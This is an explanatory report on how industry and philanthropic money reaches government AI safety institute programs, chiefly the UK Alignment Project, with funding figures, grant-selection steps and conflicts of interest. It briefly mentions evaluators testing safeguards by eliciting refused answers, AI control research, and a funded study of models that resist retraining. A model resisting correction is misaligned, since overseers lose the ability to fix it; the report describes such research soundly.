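# Industry and philanthropic money in government AI safety institute programs

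## What government AI institutes do and how outside money reaches them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have since formed similar bodies, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Public money pays for the British and American institutes, but foundations and AI companies contribute to some of the programs around them. The main British example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads and which funds outside researchers. The main American example is a consortium of outside organisations that works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency. Some contributors build the models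 that the two governments test, which raises the question of whether a public body can judge a company's products independently while accepting its help.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, help develop standards, and connect governments, industry and society. The European Union's AI Office does some of the same work but also regulates the AI market across the Union.

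### Testing a model

The institutes' main activity is safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves on tasks related to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks or the misuse of chemistry and biology. Testers design tasks with checkable outcomes. The model might have to break into a simulated company network, for example, or work out why a biology lab procedure keeps failing. It attempts each task many times, often with software tools, and the testers score the attempts. They may also test the safeguards by trying to get the model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

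Before release, all of this depends on the developer, since nobody else has the model. The company has to open a private connection to it, and for some tests it has to switch off the safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them. After release, an institute can use the public product like any other customer and look for weaknesses that have turned up in use. It still needs the company's help to get a version without safeguards or to learn how the company trained the model. Access before release is more useful because the findings can still change the release.

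This access can be very selective. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, News Times reported. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

Companies mostly give this access voluntarily. An institute without regulatory powers cannot demand a model, so a company that disliked its last report could hand over the next model late or allow less time with it. The UK institute advertises its "priority access to top models" to people it hopes to recruit. Institutes therefore depend on the firms they test, even if those firms donate nothing. In October 2024, before the Alignment Project existed, Araujo and colleagues reported that some analysts thought the institutes' close relationship with industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality.

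### Two institutes and a consortium

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has had three earlier names. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. This report calls it "the UK institute" from here on.

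Its American counterpart started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ("the US centre" in this report). It evaluates frontier models, the most capable AI models.

NIST launched the US consortium in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together more than 280 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, nonprofits, and state and local governments. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and widened its scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the new scope. The consortium works through six task groups, which cover topics such as evaluation methods, documentation for AI systems, and chemical and biological security.

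The consortium helps develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI systems, but it does not test its members' products. The US centre tests the models. If a member gained influence over the centre's findings through the consortium, it would do so by shaping the methods, which is slower and less visible than pressing for a more favourable result on its own model.

### Core budgets and co-funded programs

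An institute's core budget is the public money that pays for its own staff, computing and testing. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the UK institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department said the later sums were to maintain current operations, and cautioned that actual spending may differ from the plan.

In October 2026, the Chancellor announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no dates for the sum, so £60 million remains the latest figure for a definite year, and actual spending in 2026/27 may turn out higher. News Times put the institute's government backing at £360 million in May, five months before the Chancellor's announcement, so its figure must cover something other than the £240 million and £120 million that add up to the same total.

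The American budget is much smaller. On 23 January 2026, the president signed the law that funds NIST for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in all. In the statement accompanying the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, lawmakers directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to the US centre. The $55 million is therefore a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, while the centre could receive less than its $10 million maximum.

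No newer figure exists yet. Congress was still negotiating the fiscal 2027 budget in November, and the stopgap law that keeps agencies running expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte may make the US centre more secure by writing it into law and authorising its funding. The House science committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

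Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the extra £120 million into $161 million. At that rate, the UK institute's £60 million is about $80 million, some eight times the most that the US centre could receive for fiscal 2026. The comparison is rough because the centre is part of an agency with other AI money and staff. The gap still matters for independence, because a small institute may find it hard to refuse a contribution that a large one could easily turn down.

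A co-funded program is separate from the core budget. A government body leads it, and firms, foundations or other governments pay part of the cost in cash or goods. One example is the Alignment Project, which supports research into making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts its first round at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A program that gives out grants is not necessarily co-funded. The UK institute's earlier Challenge Fund also paid outside researchers, up to £200,000 a project, but it brought in no company money. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* described it as a £5 million government program.

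### What contributors give, and who gets it

Contributors can offer more than cash. The AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* lists computing credits and private investment, as well as grants, for successful applicants. The consortium asks members for a fee and non-cash contributions. The AI Biosecurity Lab, a newer British body, will use AI to detect disease outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will be an independent non-profit, separate from the UK institute, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

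| Contribution | Who receives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Outside researchers | Alignment Project grants of £50,000 to £1 million |
| Membership fee | NIST | The fee that US consortium members pay |
| Computing credits (prepaid use of a company's computers or models) | Outside researchers, or a separate non-profit | Credits for Alignment Project researchers; OpenAI's credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab |
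| Model access | The institute's testers, NIST, or a separate non-profit | Mythos for the UK institute; models that consortium members supply |
| Staff time | NIST, or a separate non-profit | Members' experts in the consortium; Anthropic's technical support for the AI Biosecurity Lab |
| Venture investment | Researchers who turn their work into a business | Private funders' investment in commercial alignment work |

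Who receives a contribution matters as much as its size. Alignment Project grants go to researchers outside the institute, not to the people who test models. Consortium fees go to the agency that houses the US centre, which is closer to the testers, but the fees are not the testers' budget. Model access is the only contribution in the table that tested firms give directly to the testing team, and it involves no payment.

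In the Alignment Project, the institute's alignment team also offers grant holders support throughout their projects, from shaping the research to acting as a sounding board. So public employees spend part of their time on research that companies have helped to pay for, and the sums the funders announce do not include that time.

In-kind gifts are harder to value than cash. A company that donates £1 million of credits at list price gives up less than that if it has spare capacity, and the recipient can spend the credits only on that company's service. A researcher with free access to one firm's models has a reason to study those models rather than a rival's, even if the firm never asks for this. Venture investment creates a longer tie between funder and researcher, because the investor normally takes a stake in the researcher's company and gains if the company finds customers, who may well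 be AI developers.

The Biosecurity Lab suggests that these questions will grow. The two companies, whose models government institutes test, have made commitments worth up to twice the government's own stake and more than seven times the Alignment Project's first round.

### What "independence" means

When a public body takes outside money, three things can go wrong, and people tend to call all of them problems of "independence". The first is *result bias*, a shift in what a study or test reports, in a funder's favour. The second is an *agenda effect*, a shift in which questions get studied, even if every answer is sound. The third is that outsiders may stop believing that the results are unbiased and that the public body sets its own agenda, whatever the truth.

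In an invented example, an institute has £6 million of public money for outside grants and plans to split it evenly among three topics: tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, methods for supervising AI agents, and studies of how AI companies handle safety incidents. A company called Tarn adds £3 million earmarked for the inspection tools, a topic Tarn chose. In the same month, the institute's testers examine Tarn's next model and find that it can take over a simulated company network.

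Result bias would occur if the head of testing, knowing that Tarn will soon decide whether to renew its gift, let the report describe the break-in as partial when it was complete. This could happen even though none of Tarn's £3 million entered the testing budget, because the head of testing cares about both the grants and the tests. Other testers could uncover the bias by repeating the test, if Tarn gave them access.

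Outside money can shift an institute's agenda without anyone being dishonest. With Tarn's money, inspection tools receive £5 million out of £9 million, or 56 percent, where the institute had planned on a third. No topic has lost money and every resulting paper may be correct, but studies of company incidents, probably the topic least welcome to Tarn, have fallen from a third of the fund to 22 percent. The institute could undo this by moving its own £2 million from inspection tools and dividing it between the other two topics, so that each of the three had £3 million. An earmark therefore shifts the agenda only to the extent that the public body doesn't compensate for it, or can't because the gift is larger than the topic's intended share. The effect is harder to spot if the institute quietly drops incident studies from next year's call to avoid putting Tarn off, because a list of grants doesn't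 include studies that nobody proposed.

Suppose the report is accurate and the institute has rebalanced the fund, but a journalist learns that Tarn paid £3 million to the institute while it was testing Tarn's model. Readers cannot easily check the tests. This would embarrass a regulator, but its orders would still be binding. An institute that can only publish findings relies on other people believing them, so it can lose much of its influence through suspicion alone.

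Refusing Tarn's £3 million would remove the earmark and the awkward headline, but the head of testing would still need Tarn's cooperation when the company builds its next model. Evidence that an institute treats its donors gently therefore cannot, on its own, show that the donations are the reason.

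## Who paid into the Alignment Project, and how much

The invented example gave every figure, so a reader could work out how much Tarn's gift skewed the fund. The Alignment Project is a similar, real fund, but most of its backers have not published how much they gave.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Government of Canada (2025), one of the backers, put the sum at £15.9 million (C$29 million). In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants, six new backers and another £12 million. That brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Adding £12 million to the Canadian figure gives £27.9 million, which is consistent with the "over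 £27 million" in other announcements.

The Alignment Project may end up paying out less than £27m. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, AI minister Narayan (2026) described a consortium distributing "up to £27m". Grants are normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, so a funded project that stops early may not receive its full award.

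### The backers

UK AISI names 16 backers on the project's website. The table puts two of them in one row because the Canadian AI Safety Institute contributed through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity. "Foundation" here means any non-profit funder.

| Backer | Type | Joined | What it gave | Is the amount public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | July 2025 | Grants and staff time | No |
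| UK Research and Innovation (the main public research funder) | Government | July 2025 | Unspecified | No |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, which funds high-risk research) | Government | July 2025 | Unspecified | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Government | July 2025 | Grants for Canadian researchers | Yes: C$1 million, about £550,000 |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Government | February 2026 | Unspecified | No |
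| OpenAI | Tested firm | February 2026 | A cash grant | Yes: $7.5 million, about £5.6 million |
| Anthropic | Tested firm | July 2025 | Computing resources | No |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Other firm | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Only a maximum: £5 million |
| Microsoft | Other firm | February 2026 | Funding, in an unspecified form | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation | July 2025 | Unspecified | No |
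| Halcyon Futures | Foundation | July 2025 | Unspecified | No |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Foundation | February 2026 | Unspecified | No |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Foundation | February 2026 | Help in administering OpenAI's grant; any money of its own is unspecified | No |
| Safe AI Fund | Investor | July 2025 | Unspecified | No |
| Sympatico Ventures | Investor | February 2026 | Unspecified | No |

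Twelve of the 16 contributors have published no amount. The two public cash figures, from OpenAI and Canada, total about £6.15 million, or 23 percent of the project's £27 million.

The table uses "tested firm" only for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Amazon and Microsoft also build AI models. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so both investors have a financial interest in how those two companies' models fare.

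OpenAI made the largest contribution with a public figure. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the sum as $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is 21 percent of the whole fund and 47 percent of the £12 million that arrived in February 2026. If the 60 projects share £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, so OpenAI's money would pay for about 12 grants of that size. The contribution equals only about 8.5 percent of the institute's planned budget for 2025/26.

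The announcements do not break down the other £6.4 million of new money by funder, so Microsoft's contribution could be a token sum or most of it. The UK government named Microsoft in the headline of its February press release as a company pledging funds, but it gave a figure for OpenAI and not for Microsoft, mentioning only "additional support from Microsoft and others".

Canada gave far less than OpenAI, about 2 percent of the total, but attached a clearer condition. Davidson (2025) reports in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the money was "specifically" for Canadian research, so it was earmarked by country instead of by topic. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects that CIFAR chose to fund. One uses game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together. Another develops statistical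 methods for estimating failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. A third studies whether retraining can reliably correct a model that resists it, and the fourth uses simulated physics data to study how models learn.

The four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a second year possible. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, which leaves C$340,000, enough to extend two projects at the same rate. Each first-year grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the average grant across the fund.

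### Amazon's credits

AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. The project's own documents do not make clear whether the £27 million includes these credits, and the answer affects every share calculated above.

Some of the wording suggests that the credits came on top of the £15 million. Davidson puts the fund at over £15 million and introduces the credits with "in addition". UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants, that it had £15 million "available for distribution" to successful proposals, and separately described a "substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers".

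Other wording suggests that the £15 million included the computing credits. The "in addition" list also contains venture investment and advice from the institute's staff, so the phrase may only mean "as well as grants". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* presents a single £15 million fund and says that a researcher's "funding package" may combine cash, computing credits and expert support. The credits were probably extra, since a sum "available for distribution" sounds like grant money, but the wording is too loose to be certain.

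OpenAI provided between about a sixth and a quarter of the fund, depending on how one counts the £5 million in credits. If the credits were in addition to the £27 million, the backers' support came to as much as £32 million, and OpenAI provided at least 17.5 percent of it. If the £27 million includes all the credits, OpenAI provided about 25 percent of the remaining £22 million.

Anthropic's contribution is even harder to value. LatestLY's *Anthropic joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project to contribute compute resources* (2025) reproduces the company's launch-day post, which mentions computing resources but gives no amount. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also names Anthropic, alongside AWS, as a source of computing. The project's website now offers researchers cloud computing and API credits, which pay for using a company's models through software.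 API credits are the most likely form of Anthropic's contribution, since the company sells access to models and not to data centres.

### How much was UK public money

Three of the backers are British public bodies: the institute, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. None has published its contribution, and the announcements give only enough information to calculate a maximum for their combined share, not a minimum. Subtracting OpenAI's and Canada's money from the £27 million total leaves about £20.9 million, or 77 percent. If the total also includes the full value of Amazon's credits, the maximum is £15.9 million, or 59 percent. The true figure must be lower, because the foundations, the investors, Microsoft, Anthropic and Australia presumably gave something too.

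The government's share of the Alignment Project's funding is the most important missing figure, because it determines whether the government could offset its donors' earmarks. It could do so easily if it supplied two thirds of the money, but if it supplied a fifth, the other backers' preferences would largely decide what the fund as a whole supports. The government could publish its share without revealing any company's contribution.

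### Companies that are not on the list

Google is the most conspicuous absence from the list of funders, though it evidently works closely with UK AISI. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a research memorandum with the institute, which features it on its home page as a deepening partnership. Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is on the project's advisory board. Meta and xAI, two other large developers, are not on the list either.

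If donations made the institute more lenient, its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should be less critical than its reports on Google's. This comparison would be rough, because the institute depends on all three companies for access.

### How the money reaches researchers

The Alignment Project's "pooled funding" seems to be a looser arrangement than a single account that every backer pays into and the government spends. Researchers apply through the department's online portal, but each successful project's agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the host organisation, usually the university or non-profit that employs the lead researcher. The money goes directly to the host, which pays any collaborators elsewhere.

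Under this arrangement, money can travel by several routes:

- **The department's own grants.** The UK institute funds some projects directly. It recommended that these last four to six months, against six to 24 months for the Alignment Project's grants in general, so researchers planning longer work may have relied more on other backers.
- **Agreements with another funder.** A backer can contract with the host itself. Canada's money probably travels this way, since CIFAR counts the four Canadian projects as part of its own research program.
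- **OpenAI's grant.** Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs funds on behalf of donors, is "supporting the grant's administration", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI does not explain whether Renaissance holds the money, signs the agreements or only handles paperwork. Renaissance also appears on the list of backers, and that may be for its administrative work alone.
- **Venture investment.** Companies can apply, but they may receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

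Direct payments from companies to universities have a mixed effect on independence. The money never enters the institute's accounts, so the institute cannot come to depend on it for salaries or testing. But the researcher may then answer to a private funder under a contract that the government is not party to. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, although OpenAI says its money had no influence on selection. Separate agreements could also help explain the missing breakdown, since no single set of public accounts has to include them all.

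The investors can support companies that the department might have to turn away under the UK's subsidy rules. An applicant that counts as a business could be ineligible if it had already received more than £315,000 in small public subsidies over three financial years, but private money is not a public subsidy.

Whichever route the money takes, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows it to cover all eligible costs, including salaries, small equipment, travel and overheads, but not lobbying. Cloud computing and software licences are also eligible, so some of the money may return to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft through ordinary purchases.

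Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. In its answers to applicants, the institute does not specify whether those others include the companies that back the project. This hardly matters for research published in a public paper, but a company could save substantial money if it could use a patented method for free.

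### Why governments and companies pooled their money

At the launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that alignment research was urgent, short of resources and too slow to keep up with AI development. He wanted governments, companies, philanthropists and investors to close the gaps together. Spending at the time lends some support to his point about resources. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field and Transformer's own main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million, or about $20 million, was well above that, although some of its grants last more than a year.

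However, Britain may not have needed the companies' money. The same article reports that ARIA had already announced £59 million for its own Safeguarded AI program. That is more than twice what the Alignment Project's whole coalition eventually raised, so British public bodies could evidently find sums of this size for AI safety when they made it a priority.

Researchers' need for computing is a better reason to involve companies. Many experiments on large models cost more than a university group can afford, and a cloud provider can donate computing for less than a government would pay for it. John Davies of AWS said the credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test the safety of models.

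Ministers had a commercial reason too. In its launch announcement, the government said that lack of trust was one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and that solving alignment would remove it and help Britain keep its competitive edge. Companies that sell AI also want adoption, so they can easily share this cause with a government. The overlap is also a reason to watch the research agenda, because a company benefits along with the public when research makes its product more reliable, but loses money when research concludes that the product should stay off the market, even though that conclusion serves the public.

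OpenAI explained its contribution more fully than any other company did. It argued that labs like its own are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It said outside researchers can explore theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans but would still matter if today's methods stopped working. It chose the Alignment Project because the institute already had a coalition, a working grant process and proposals that experts had reviewed.

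That division of labour is sensible, and it is consistent with the range of the 60 funded projects, which draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. But it also leaves the study of the most advanced models largely to the companies that own them, and that research is the most likely to reveal something embarrassing about a particular product.

The other backers said less. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the project would bring greater focus to understanding how AI systems work. Schmidt Sciences hoped to attract researchers from other fields, and ARIA saw the project as a complement to Safeguarded AI. None of them mentioned the goodwill a donor might gain with a government, but one would not expect to read about that in a press release.

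### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government and the institute said that a second round would open that summer, but it did not. By August, a notice on the project's website said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that the AI Security Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. According to the same website, the first round awarded over £27 million, which is everything the backers had announced. A second round would have needed new contributions, and OpenAI had described its grant as paying for more projects "in the current round" without promising anything for a later one. Staff time may also have been short, because the institute assigned one of its researchers to help each shortlisted applicant.

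The companies seem unlikely to have lost interest in paying for British government programs. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made far larger commitments to the AI Biosecurity Lab, as EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reported. The two firms may have preferred a different cause, or the government may have steered them towards one. Either way, a field that relies on voluntary contributions can lose its funding without anyone announcing a cut.

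The August notice said the institute expected to run "further academic grant programs", but gave no name or date. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the first of the institute's earlier, smaller schemes, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which supported 20 projects on the risks that AI poses to infrastructure and society. The government-funded Challenge Fund was open only to academic institutions and non-profits. If the next program follows that model, the institute will have less money to award but will not have to satisfy corporate donors.

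## How Alignment Project grants were chosen and where a funder could influence them

The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those, or 59 percent. The UK government said the winners came from eight countries. Most rejections therefore came early, when institute staff read short application forms. If the institute kept to its timetable, this early screening took place five months before OpenAI and Microsoft publicly joined the project.

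A proposal went through these steps:

| Step | Who decided | What a funder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | The institute, with guidance from its advisory board | Nothing formal |
| Expression of interest | Institute staff | Remove an applicant that failed background checks |
| Refinement of the full proposal | The applicant, with help from an institute researcher | Nothing formal |
| Assessment | A separate panel, which made recommendations | Score proposals by its own criteria |
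| Selection | A selection board | Unclear, because the institute did not explain how funders' scores counted |
| Funding agreement | The funder or funders, and the host organisation | Sign the agreement, and add terms for companies |
| Payment and monitoring | The funder or funders, and the institute's project team | End the funding or ask for part of it back if a project failed |
| Final report | The institute's project team | Nothing formal |

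### The research agenda

When the institute opened the round in July 2025, it published a list of research questions. A project was in scope under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* if it would help stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt (AI control), or help design systems that don't attempt them. The institute sorted its questions by academic discipline and invited good ideas from outside the list.

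UK AISI said on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that it had deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also admitted the list was uneven, with more detail on subjects its own teams "or our collaborators" had worked on. Many of the questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work people cannot easily check, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. The institute asked readers not to mistake detail for importance. But applicants had only six weeks, and a question is easier to answer when somebody has already broken it into parts.

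Funders had no formal say over this list, but the AI Security Institute suggested that applicants look for further ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that specialises in AI control. Google is not among the project's backers, so a donation cannot explain why DeepMind's list was included. The institute more likely chose these organisations because they publish much of the field's research. It also employs senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who presumably brought their ideas of what matters with them. An agenda can shift towards the companies' interests in these ways even if none of them funds it.

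### From 800 applications to 101

The first form was short. An applicant had up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 to justify the budget. The institute's researchers then judged each eligible application on five criteria:

- **Relevance.** The project should fit the Alignment Project's aims, and preferably its published questions.
- **Feasibility.** The plan should be realistic for the time and money requested.
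- **Innovation.** The work should go beyond a small improvement on existing research.
- **Actionability.** The project should produce something that others can use.
- **Capacity.** The team should have the skills and resources to finish.

An application had to pass all five. UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If 800 applicants had used their full word allowance, reviewers would have had to read almost a million words in five working days. The institute may have missed the date, but reviewers on a similar schedule would have relied heavily on an applicant's reputation and on how closely a proposal resembled the published questions.

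Actionability is the criterion most likely to favour a company's interests. The institute asked applicants to consider how their research met "industry or regulatory needs" for developing or deploying AI safely. A better training method clearly meets an industry need. Showing that no available method is good enough would be just as valuable to a regulator, but it would be harder to present as something people can use.

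Funders' one power at this stage came from background checks. Applicants had to give the institute and its partners information for these checks, and either could remove an application if the answers did not satisfy them. The institute said the checks covered fraud, financial stability and eligibility, so a funder could hardly have used them openly to block a topic.

Applicants also gave the partners permission to process the data on the form, so a backer could probably read proposals long before the research became public. This early access would have some value for a company with its own alignment researchers, even if the company never scores a proposal.

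### From 101 to 60

Each shortlisted team worked for about three weeks with a "research sponsor", an institute researcher who commented on the scope, methods, risks and budget. UK AISI barred sponsors from the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will naturally want it funded. However, sponsors had also reviewed the first-stage applications, so the separate panel provided a fresh judgement on which 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals to fund, but not on which 101 of the 800 applications to shortlist.

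The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. In its February announcement, the institute referred to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be the same two bodies under different names. The institute did not name the members of either body in that announcement or in its instructions to applicants, so an outsider cannot check whether any of them worked for a backer.

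Under the institute's August 2025 guidance, each funder in the coalition could also "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and final decisions would follow from the review or reviews. In its separate answers to applicants, the institute wrote that "certain funders" might apply additional scoring, which suggests it already had particular backers in mind.

Such a rule is reasonable because none of these funders could leave the choice entirely to a British panel. A charity has to spend its money on its charitable purposes, a venture investor has to judge whether a business can make a profit, and Canada's money was only for Canadian research.

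The guidance can be read in two different ways. On the narrow reading, a funder's scores decided only what its own money would support, which is ordinary earmarking. On the broad reading, the board considered those scores alongside the panel's when it decided on the whole fund, so a company could have helped to block a project it was never going to fund. The institute did not explain which reading was correct or how much weight the scores carried. The right to score also did not depend on the size of the gift. As written, the guidance gave Anthropic, which contributed computing resources, the same right as the institute itself.

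A rejected applicant would have had little chance of finding out, because the institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback beyond the help that shortlisted teams received before they submitted.

### OpenAI's statement

When OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026, it wrote that its funding did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process". OpenAI said the money would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the current round could support.

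This is compatible with the August guidance, which gave funders an option they were free to ignore. The timing also supports OpenAI's account. Full applications were due on 15 October, and the institute had planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. By February, OpenAI could describe a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. A donor arriving that late would have struggled to affect the research questions, the shortlist or the panel's scores.

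Still, OpenAI's statement does not rule out that the company had a say in which projects its money paid for. OpenAI could have picked its favourites from the reviewed proposals without influencing the existing process, because that process was over, and every project it picked would have been "already-vetted". The more natural reading is that OpenAI let the institute work down its own list. That would fit OpenAI's explanation that it gave the money to support ideas outside any one company's plans. But OpenAI spoke only for itself, and UK AISI did not mention funders' scoring when it announced the winners.

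### Three ways to spend £5.6 million

Letting a funder choose projects from a ranked list can produce very different results from using its money to fund the next projects on the list. Suppose every grant is the average £450,000 and the panel has ranked all 101 shortlisted proposals. The original £15 million pays for about 33 projects and leaves 68 without funding. A company's £5.6 million then pays for about 12 more, making 45. This example leaves out the other new money that brought the real total to 60. Suppose also that a third of the proposals at every level of the ranking concern tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, and that the company prefers this topic.

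| What the company pays for | Projects funded | Inspection projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers 34 to 45 in the ranking | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| 12 inspection projects from the remaining 68 | 45 | 23 | 51% |
| 12 of the top 33, while the original fund moves on to numbers 34 to 45 | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| 12 of the top 33, while the original fund shrinks | 33 | 11 | 33% |

If the company's money follows the ranking, the company affects only how many projects receive grants. The panel's preferences decide the rest.

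If the company picks its own 12 projects from the remaining 68, it can fill all 12 places with inspection projects, because about 23 are available. Just over half of the portfolio would then be on its favourite topic. To restore the balance, the institute would have to drop eight of the 11 inspection projects that its panel ranked in the top 33, and few public bodies would reject some of their best proposals to correct for a donor's preference. A company with no favourite topic would also change the outcome if it ignored the ranking. If it chose at random from the 68, it would on average pick only two of the 12 projects that the panel ranked next.

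The company can also choose among the projects that the original fund would have supported anyway. It might take all 11 inspection projects in the top 33 and one other. The original fund can then spend the money for those 12 on numbers 34 to 45. The final list is the same as if the company had followed the ranking, so its choice doesn't affect the agenda. But 12 research teams now have a contract with the company, which could matter when they publish.

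That result depends on the original fund staying at £15 million. If the government takes back the £5.4 million that the company's gift freed, the gift saves the government money, but the round still supports 33 projects, the same number as without it.

To tell these cases apart, the institute would have to publish both who funded each winner and where the panel ranked each project before any funder added a score. With only the funders' names, a company that paid for every inspection project in the top 33 would look as if it had taken control of the topic, although the portfolio would be exactly what the panel wanted. The institute could list the 41 unsuccessful proposals anonymously. If the 60 winners were the panel's top 60, nobody overrode the panel. Any gaps in the ranking would need explaining, though some would have innocent causes, such as a failed background check or Canada's earmark.

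Some recipients have named their funder. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, credited the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with a two-year grant that will pay for five full-time researchers. The UK institute had recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, so either it relaxed that advice or the German centre named the department because it leads the coalition rather than because it paid. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, attributed two grants to the Canadian program at CIFAR. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* credits the UK institute with choosing two Stanford projects but does not name their funder.

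Canada's four projects are the clearest case of a funder applying its own criterion. A strong proposal from Brazil could not have received CIFAR's money, however highly the panel ranked it. The restriction's effect on the overall program is small, and CIFAR was open about it. A public earmark by country is also much easier to judge than a private preference for certain topics.

### The advisory board

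Seven outside experts advise the Alignment Project, and several have ties to its backers, to tested firms or to a winning project. How much those ties matter depends on the board's role, which official descriptions leave unclear. UK AISI says the advisers "guide the direction and research focus". The UK government described the project as "guided by" the board in July 2025 and as "led by" it by February 2026. The institute's account of how it judged applications mentions no role for the board. Based on the public record, the advisers could influence the research questions but did not choose which projects won grants.

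Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has the closest tie to a funder. He sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported at the launch, when OpenAI was not yet a backer. When the government announced OpenAI's money seven months later, its press release listed Kolter among the advisers but gave only his university post. A company director has a duty to the company, so readers of the press release could reasonably have expected to learn of the connection. Kolter is also a grantee of another backer, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025).

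The website lists Sydney Levine as a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Because the institute tests Google's models, this affiliation raises much the same question about the agenda as an adviser from a donor would. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose list of ideas the institute recommended to applicants. The recommendation is unsurprising because Redwood is a leading group in AI control, but it gave applicants who followed Redwood's thinking a head start.

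Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, both advises the fund and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Schmidt Sciences has also supported his research. In its announcement, UK AISI listed LawZero first among three featured projects and named Bengio as its founder, but did not mention his advisory role or the size of the grant. Outsiders cannot tell whether he stayed out of the decision, though LawZero may well have won on merit, since Bengio is one of the best-known researchers in the field.

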